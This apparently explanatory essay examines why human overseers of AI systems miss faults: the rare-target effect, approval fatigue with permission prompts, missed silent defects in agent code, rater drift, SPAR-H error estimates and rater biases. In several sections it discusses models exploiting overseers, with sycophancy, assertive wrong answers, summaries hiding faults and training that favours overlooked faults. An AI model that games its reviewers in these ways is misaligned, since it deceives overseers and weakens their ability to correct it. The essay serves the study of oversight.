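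People also miss things more often when the things are rare, even if the people looking aren't tired. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In typical experiments, people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and researchers vary only how often a target is there. Miss rates can rise from 10% when targets are common to 30% or 40% when they are rare, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

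The usual explanation is a threshold shift, and the results in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* are consistent with it. People found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one and 40% when a tenth did, while their false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from about 2.3 to 2.4, while the threshold (c) rose from about 0.9 to 1.45.

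Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

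The effect also appears in real clinical work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they read the same mammograms in a set where cancer was common.

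The formula for the best threshold justifies a shift like this when faults are rare only if missing a fault is not much worse than raising a false alarm. A miss is far worse in cancer screening, and also when the fault is a command that would wipe a database.

How often people miss a target may depend on how rare that particular kind of target is. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an overseer who regularly catches an agent's common bugs may still miss a rare error, such as the agent leaking a password.

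The threshold shift was considerably larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right than in experiments that gave no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which reinforces the habit of answering "nothing there".

Someone supervising an AI agent gets this feedback unevenly. They learn immediately when a sound command they approved works, but the damage from a faulty one may take weeks to appear. If the explanation is correct, ordinary work with a good agent should raise the threshold at least as much as the laboratory did, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

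### Lapses or a higher threshold?

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the experimenters asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else.

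Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, minds wandered more in the group that rarely saw targets. Once a statistical model accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets added little to its predictions. On this view, long stretches without a target bore people, their minds wander, and most of the extra misses are lapses of attention.

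But lapses alone can't explain why false alarms fall when targets become rare. In this experiment, people whose minds wandered made more false alarms, yet the group with rare targets made fewer than the other group, as we would expect from a higher threshold. The winning models also usually led by only a small margin, and Dewis and colleagues themselves conclude that rarity has some direct effect as well.

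The experiment gave participants no feedback, so that they couldn't learn of a mistake and then blame it on mind wandering. Caruso and colleagues found the smallest threshold shifts when people got no feedback. Lapses may therefore account for a larger share of the misses in that case, and threshold shifts for a smaller one.

### Approving command after command

Permission prompts appear constantly and rarely involve a fault. Users can see so many that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. When Anthropic first described its automated check, it reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, slightly below the later figure of 97%.

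The study with planted commands is better evidence of fatigue than either approval rate. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands don't seem to have become harder to judge, because the automated check blocked them at the same rate regardless of session length.

A rise of about 0.7 in the threshold, slightly more than the difference between Ana and Carla, could explain this decline. So could lapses, if the share of prompts that people read fell by about 70%. Lapses seem more plausible because Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. But without a false-alarm rate or a comparison of obvious dangers with subtle ones, the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic also published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with its own product.

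Some users respond to permission prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

A prompt that nearly always concerns a safe command is like an alarm that is nearly always false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures on such alarms from computer security and hospitals. One industry survey found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't act on 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and staff become slower to respond to the real ones. It is reasonable for analysts to ignore a type of alert that has always been harmless, but they will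 then miss a real threat if one arrives.

### Code that looks fine

An overseer can also fail while working quite hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that violated one of the requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

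Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, such as inspecting the code or trying an example. But in 23 cases, the extra checking was only generic, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to check its own work.

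In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with only charges doesn't reveal the defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund does, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of this kind in 35 of the 71 cases, but in five of those they looked at the result without realising what it meant.

In visual search, people have a threshold for calling something a target and a quitting threshold, which is how long they search before deciding that nothing is there. An overseer who stops too early doesn't see the evidence of a fault, so their sensitivity is low even though they have the skill to recognise the fault. Being stricter about what they did see wouldn't help. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, which fits this account, though some of the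 extra time must have gone into the fixing.

Seeing the agent fail may restore some caution. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the group with the intervening task had only six people.

The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure only makes people more alert for a while, performance should later fall back to about that level, or four out of 11. A fall to one suggests that those six people, or the tasks they happened to get, were unusual. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task, but that adjustment does little to make up for having only six people.

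Feedback on missed defects seems to have worked better. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the gain. One participant also said the results made them suspect a trap, which people have less reason to do in everyday work.

### Raters over a long labelling job

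Preference labellers, by contrast, judge a steady stream of items, often with no feedback. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. All three were native speakers, and each labelled every tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear.

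The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

P is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label, and k is the number of labels available. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, that means agreement between pairs of annotators fell from about 94% to 68%. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as excellent by a common convention but doesn't show the decline.

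Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the annotators were working partly on autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and rose consistently for two of the three annotators. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because randomly ordered labels in the same proportions as the finished dataset would average runs of about 1.6. A batch with fewer positive tweets would also have longer runs, even if the annotators were paying attention.

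Speed didn't explain the disagreement either. Annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but agreement held steady during the biggest speed-up and fell most sharply after the pace had settled. The best predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time the three annotators labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. These time gaps grew in later batches, when the students had tests and deadlines.

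The researchers attribute this to scheduling and drift. But the three annotators reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they may well have been sitting in the same room. If they talked about the hard cases, the early agreement was inflated, and the later figures are closer to what independent annotators would produce. The timestamps don't rule this out. The study also has no correct labels to compare against, so falling agreement can't show whose labels got worse.

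When the right answers are known, researchers can see whether an individual annotator's accuracy declines. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked at CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small pictures of things like cats, ships and trucks. They identified nine annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower in the second half of their session than in the first. The checks therefore don't catch every decline. Because Mou and colleagues picked these nine for having declined, we can't use them to estimate how common decline is, and in a large dataset a few people will do worse in the second half by chance.

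Tiredness doesn't always lead people to approve bad work. Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at a workshop, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The equivalent in AI oversight is rejecting more sound outputs. The radiologists had either become worse at telling healthy cases from diseased ones or more inclined to call a case suspicious, and we can't tell which from specificity alone. A radiologist who is unsure has good reason to call the patient back, whereas a programmer who is unsure about a command can dismiss the prompt by approving it.

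A change in approvals over a session shows fatigue only if the early and late cases are comparable. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero over a session and recovered after a meal break. Many people concluded that hungry or tired judges are harsh. Critics replied that the cases weren't heard in random order, because prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come last before a break. Late prompts in a coding session can differ from early ones in the same way.

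### Whether supervising agents erodes the ability to do it

Rest should end lapses caused by fatigue, but it won't restore a skill that someone has stopped practising. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that this loss of skill is the larger problem.

They argue that an agent's users have to get their own work done while they are also supposed to check every step the agent takes, which comes with more plans, logs and explanations than anyone can read. So users skim and approve. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep their skills sharp. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine handles, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person. Beginners are worse off, since they may never acquire the skills at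 all.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could feed back into training. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training on a tired user's quick approvals rewards whatever made the output easy to approve, such as a confident summary or a plan simplified for skimming.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, and answer that using these takes attention and knowledge, both of which they expect to decline.

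The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from other kinds of AI use or from self-reports. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the argument little support, since participants who frequently handed multi-step work to agents fixed about as many silent defects as those who rarely did. However, that comparison is too small to rule out a real effect, and it covers different people at a single point in time. A proper test would follow the same people for months and measure how well they find faults without AI help.

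At one large company, however, a heavier review load did not seem to let more bad code through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. If overloaded reviewers had been approving bad code, we would expect reverts to rise.

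Part of the explanation is that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that the average reviewer looked at grew by a factor of about 1.6, rather than doubling. Reviewers also left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others, so they don't seem to have been approving those changes without reading them.

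Similar changes may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased in public AI research code from 224 organisations. The typical gap in review rates between AI-written pull requests and others was 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

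Reverts are also a poor measure of missed faults, because someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues also considered follow-up fixes as a sign of lenient review, but a fix requires someone to notice the fault too. The silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted would have caused no reverts until a customer complained about a missing refund, and a security hole might cause none for years. The revert figures are decent evidence that the company didn't ship many more obvious failures. They are little evidence about subtle ones, and no evidence about whether its developers could still find faults without help.

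### Could strain change what raters prefer?

The fatigue studies so far concern people who miss or misjudge something. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that working conditions could also change what raters want from an answer. They say they have no direct evidence that this has happened to the raters for any AI model.

Reports on content moderation and safety labelling describe distressing work, with repeated exposure to violence and abuse, high daily quotas, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Preference raters may work for the same contractors and rotate between tasks, so strain from moderating could carry over into their rating work. They may also see distressing material when they compare replies to users who write about suicide or abuse.

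Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain would come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without reservation, and are slow to give advice. If a fraction f of the labels comes from such raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing this kind of reply by δ, the average chance across all labels rises by f × δ. For illustration, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. If raters' moods varied independently around a stable average, the effect would be ordinary noise, but a shared and lasting strain would move many labels in the same direction.

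They make five predictions, and compare them with what would happen if developers had simply trained models to be warmer everywhere:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen.
- The resulting style in models is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotionally difficult prompts and least on neutral ones.
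- On prompts from people in distress, affected models spend more of the reply on validation before they redirect the user.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as those that express suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that AI companies hold. The other four are about how finished models behave, which could have many causes. A company might deliberately make its model more comforting when users are upset, which would produce most of the same patterns even if no raters were strained. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this alternative explanation.

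The direction of the shift is also a guess. They derive it partly from attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and reassurance. But a rater exhausted by other people's suffering might just as easily become impatient with emotional replies. According to research that Conklin and colleagues summarise, acute stress narrows attention and impairs working memory and judgment, although moderate stress can improve performance. These impairments would lead to lapses and lower sensitivity without changing the rater's values.

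The hypothesis would gain support if raters' preferences drifted during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, and the drift remained after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Stable preferences would count against it. A company with its own raters could run a stronger test by randomly assigning them to distressing or neutral material, then giving both groups the same comparisons. If the two groups make equally many factual mistakes but choose different replies to a grieving user, the strain has changed what the raters in the first group value.

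## Estimating human error rates from working conditions

A company that relies on people to check an AI system's work might want a single figure for how often a tired, stressed reviewer makes mistakes. Nuclear engineers have produced figures like this since the 1970s. In their field, human reliability analysis, they estimate the chance that an operator will fail at a particular task, such as diagnosing a leak in time, and then use that estimate in a larger calculation of how likely an accident is.

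### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason divided human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does something else. In a lapse, they forget part of what they meant to do. In a mistake, they do exactly what they intended, but the plan was wrong.

A programmer makes a slip if they see that a command is dangerous but approve it out of habit. They have a lapse if they mean to test how the code handles refunds, stop to answer a colleague, and then approve the code untested. (Reason's term "lapse" is narrower than "lapse of attention", which includes never looking at all.) They make a mistake if they approve the code because it passed the automated checks, believing that this proves it correct.

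People often notice a slip straight away, so an undo button or a short delay can prevent the damage. A forgotten step is harder to notice because nothing happens, but a checklist helps. These measures do little against a mistake, because the overseer thinks they were right. They need information that contradicts their belief to notice the error.

Mistakes are also more likely than slips to remain in training data. Slips are mostly random, but raters who have learned the same rule of thumb tend to misapply it in the same places.

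### How SPAR-H turns conditions into a probability

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis) is one of the simpler methods for estimating error rates. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The first version appeared in 1995, and the official report on the current version in 2005. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it.

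The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting complicated evidence to simply deciding to act, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, such as by pressing a button, and has a base error probability of 0.001, which represents simple slips and lapses. Checking an AI system's output is nearly all diagnosis.

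Next, the analyst rates eight working conditions, called performance shaping factors. Each rating has a multiplier. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the values from the 2005 report. These are the ones for diagnosis when the reactor is running:

| Factor | Ratings that raise the error probability | Ratings that lower it |
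|---|---|---|
| Available time | barely adequate 10; inadequate: certain failure | extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | high 2; extreme 5 | none |
| Complexity | moderate 2; high 5 | obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low 10 | high 0.5 |
| Procedures | poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | diagnostic 0.5 |
| Equipment and displays | poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | good 0.5 |
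| Fitness for duty | degraded 5; unfit: certain failure | none |
| Work processes | poor 2 | good 0.8 |

The ratings "normal" and "insufficient information" both have a multiplier of 1, so an analyst who knows nothing about a reviewer's training gets the same estimate as one who knows it was adequate.

The estimate is the base probability times all the multipliers. Several bad ratings can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so SPAR-H has an adjustment. If P₀ is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers, the adjusted probability is

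$$P = \frac{P_0 M}{P_0(M-1)+1}$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. If M is 50, the odds become 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 0.34. The probability stays below 1 however large M gets.

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to approve an agent's repair to a payment system during an outage, at the end of a double shift. The analyst rates stress as high (2), complexity as high (5) and fitness for duty as degraded (5), with everything else normal. M is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, so the adjusted probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.34. This probability illustrates the method and is not a measured error rate for people who review AI systems.

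The reviewer might also reach the right decision and then click the wrong button. The three multipliers have the same values for action, so the adjusted probability of a wrong click is about 0.05. The chance of at least one of the two errors is 0.34 + 0.05 − (0.34 × 0.05), or about 0.37.

Whether the analyst gets 0.34 depends on which instructions they follow. The 2005 worksheets require the adjustment whenever three or more factors are rated as harmful. Whaley and colleagues describe it as a remedy for results above 1, so by their account the estimate here would stay at 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

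The worksheet rule can also, oddly, give a harder job a lower error probability. A reviewer with no procedure to follow (50) and high stress (2) gets an error probability of 1. If the task is also moderately complex (2), there are three harmful factors, so the adjustment applies and the probability falls to 0.67.

Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice. If the reviewer is stressed only because the repair is complex, the analyst should rate either stress or complexity as harmful and the other as normal. Without the multiplier for stress, the estimate for a wrong diagnosis is 0.25, so two analysts who agree on the facts could reasonably arrive at estimates anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5.

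### What a second checker adds

A company might respond to these figures by adding a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 1% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss one fault in 10,000. But the second reviewer may err for the same reason as the first, which human reliability analysts call dependence. SPAR-H's five levels of dependence come from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983.

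In the table, P is the probability that the second reviewer would fail if the two were independent. The last two columns assume that P and the first reviewer's failure rate are both 1%.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's failure probability after the first has failed | When P is 1% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
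| High | (1 + P)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The formulas in effect assume that the second reviewer sometimes repeats the first one's error and otherwise judges independently. At high dependence, the second reviewer repeats the error half the time, which limits how much a better second reviewer can help. Replacing one who fails 1% of the time when judging independently with one who fails 0.1% of the time lowers the second reviewer's failure rate after a first error only from 50.5% to 50.05%.

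Two reviewers in the same state as the one in the payment example would each have an error probability of 0.34. If their errors were independent, both would fail about 11% of the time. High dependence raises this to 22%, so the second reviewer catches only a third of what the first one missed.

To choose a level, the SPAR-H analyst considers whether the same people perform both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether any new cues appear in between. Whaley and colleagues treat these as clues to whether one wrong understanding of the situation carries over from the first task to the second. They quote the reliability analyst Anthony Spurgin, who argues that actions are connected when the same instrument readings lead to both.

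By this reasoning, two engineers who both rely on an agent's summary of its own work make dependent judgments, even if they never speak to each other. If the second engineer runs a new test, they have a chance to correct any misunderstanding that both took from the summary.

For chains of checkers, SPAR-H also requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence if the third event is a second checker's error, and at least high dependence for a fourth event. The 50% figure is therefore not SPAR-H's standard assumption for a second checker. Whaley and colleagues found that analysts were applying the rule too widely. They limit it to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder to catch an error, and whose relationship with the operator makes a shared error likely. Their example is two people who know and trust each other and check without a form.

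When the rule does apply, it makes a large difference. Suppose the original error and a miss by each of three checkers all have a base probability of 1%. If these failures were independent, an error would occur and get past all three checkers once in 100 million cases. With low dependence for the first checker, moderate for the second and high for the third, this would happen about once in 22,000 cases.

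In their guidance, Whaley and colleagues are sceptical of tiny probabilities in general. They point out that a man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so it makes little sense to claim that an operator fails less often than that. They suggest never setting a single error probability below 1 in 100,000.

Human reliability analysts disagree about whether to presume dependence. Under THERP, analysts treat dependence as normal between the small steps of a task and must justify assuming independence. For larger tasks, Whaley and colleagues consider dependence the exception and want a psychological reason for assuming it. For AI review, presuming dependence seems safer when the second reviewer sees the same summary as the first, because the shared summary already provides such a reason. In a newer NRC model, analysts examine how the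 first failure changes the conditions for later tasks, instead of relying on what the two tasks have in common.

### Where the numbers came from

Many of SPAR-H's multipliers are expert judgments or values borrowed from other tasks. Boring and Blackman, who worked at the laboratory that developed the method, traced them to their sources. The base probability of 0.01 is THERP's figure for a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The base probability of 0.001 comes from a 1975 reactor safety study's estimate of how often someone operates the wrong switch.

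The multiplier of 5 for high complexity is based on error rates for responding to alarms. THERP gives an error probability of 0.001 for responding to three alarms at once and 0.005 for six, and the developers took the second figure as their standard for a highly complex task. The multiplier may be sensible for a control room, but there is no particular reason why reading 2,000 lines of unfamiliar code should raise the error rate by the same factor.

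The multipliers for fitness for duty have even weaker support. The developers found little evidence on degrees of impairment, so the 1995 version used a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25 for anyone unfit. The later versions added "degraded fitness" with a multiplier of 5, slightly above the value in another method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. Using 25 instead of 5 in the payment example would raise the estimated error rate from 0.34 to 0.72.

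Multipliers below 1 had no counterpart in THERP, and the developers mostly inferred them from expert judgment. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. They write that the approach "does not guarantee valid HEP [human error probability] estimates".

These problems extend beyond SPAR-H. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that the whole field still lacks good data and relies on expert judgment.

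The factors also overlap in practice. An earlier study by Boring found that analysts' ratings of available time and stress were correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2014) attributes this partly to the definitions, since a shortage of time usually causes the time pressure that SPAR-H counts as stress. The correlation alone doesn't prove double counting, because rushed tasks may also be stressful for other reasons.

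Laumann and Rasmussen would change several of SPAR-H's multipliers, including raising the one for operators with no training on the task from 10 to 50. They also object that SPAR-H measures experience mainly in months, citing a meta-analysis which found that job performance depended more on how often people had done a task than on how long they had been in the job. If the same is true of AI review, a year of approving routine commands would be poor preparation for spotting a rare kind of sabotage.

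### Predictions against real crews

In two large tests of human reliability analysis (HRA), teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents, and the organisers compared the predictions with what real crews did. Teams' estimates for the same event could differ considerably, even when they used the same method. An NRC report covers the lessons from the first study, an international one that used a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2019) covers both that study and the American one that followed.

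The international study had only 14 licensed crews, which is very few for checking small probabilities. If crews fail at a task 1% of the time, there is an 87% chance that none of the 14 will fail. If none do, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level. A study of this size can reveal that a task rated as easy is in fact very hard, but it can't show whether SPAR-H's base probability should be 0.01 or 0.001.

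In 2006, the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each method. One result is the general method that Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) describe in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*.

### From control rooms to AI review

The planted-command study suggests how inaccurate SPAR-H's estimates could be outside a control room. About 86% of Anthropic's testers did not refuse a clearly dangerous command. SPAR-H's base error probability for diagnosis is 1%, and rating the danger as obvious would lower it to 0.1%. Raising 1% to 86% with the adjusted formula would take a combined multiplier of about 630. An analyst could account for most of that by rating procedures as unavailable and experience as low, but few would probably have chosen those ratings before seeing the result. The testers also had much less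 at stake than reactor operators.

SPAR-H also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so we can't use it to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity or threshold. It applies a single multiplier for fatigue, although in the experiments on tired and bored observers, fatigue sometimes changed sensitivity and sometimes changed the threshold.

Better data could fix both problems. Someone could measure how often reviewers miss faults in AI-written code under different conditions and use those rates instead of the nuclear figures. A harder problem would remain, because training an AI system on its overseers' approvals favours faults that the overseers overlook. In a reactor, a valve may fail at an awkward moment, but not because operators tend to overlook that valve.

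Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of plain faults and 60% of hidden faults, which the usual tests don't reveal. At first, one faulty output in ten has a hidden fault, so the reviewer misses 10.5% of faulty outputs. The developer then trains the next version of the system to imitate the approved outputs, and 57% of the faulty outputs among them have hidden faults. If the new version produces plain and hidden faults in those proportions, the reviewer will miss 36% of its faulty outputs. After another round of training, the reviewer will miss 57%.

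These numbers are invented. The system may well produce fewer faulty outputs overall, because the reviewer keeps removing the obvious ones. But the reviewer is no more tired or stressed than before, and the code may look no more complex. An analyst who had measured the 10.5% and saw no change in working conditions would have no reason to revise that figure.

SPAR-H can account for an agent's summaries hiding its faults only if the analyst knows that the summaries mislead. The analyst can then apply the method's rating for misleading displays, which has a multiplier of 50 and gives an error probability of 0.5, or 0.34 with the adjustment. But the analyst could miss the problem for the same reason the reviewer does.

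A reviewer's error rate needs to be measured again after each substantial round of training, using faults from the current version of the system. Reusing the old test set would only show that the reviewer still catches the old faults. A pressure gauge is different because engineers can test it against a known pressure and expect the result to hold until the gauge wears out or breaks.

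## Errors the model can cause: sycophancy and persuasive mistakes

A model can exploit an overseer's error only when the overseer responds to some cue besides quality, the model can vary that cue, and the feedback rewards the model for producing it. The flu answers that grew more confident during training met all three conditions. Without the reward, the overseer's weakness does less harm. A user who falls for flattery may make some bad decisions, but the model won't become more flattering unless someone trains it on ratings from people like that user.

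### Agreement with the user

The best-known cue is agreement with what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its influence on raters in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to mark how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features.

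Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't an error, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones. A language model scored how agreeable each reply was in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply was more agreeable, minus the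 share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

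In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user was factually right than when the user was morally wrong, as we would want. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, possibly because someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend also picks the winning reply. But some of these categories may contain only a little over a hundred comparisons, so the 23-point gap is a rough figure.

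Rewarding a model for agreeing with correct claims can also make it sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a dataset are valid, a model may learn that agreement earns reward in general. It would then also agree with users who are wrong.

### Confidence and length

Raters also find fewer faults in answers that sound certain. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write answers under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully.

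The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. With no instruction about tone, the figures were 4.3% and 20.3%, and for cautious answers they were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and they checked only about 60 answers for each tone, but neither problem seems likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 25%.

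Not every sign of expertise misleads raters. The crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in answers with technical vocabulary as in answers written for a child.

Assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such marks would probably learn to favour assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

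The same raters also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. This preference is often reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail, but it becomes a problem when the model adds words without substance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes produced longer answers of lower quality. Formatting could work the same way, but Hosking and colleagues only checked whether answers broke formatting instructions, not whether headings and bullet points impress raters.

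### What the rater can't see

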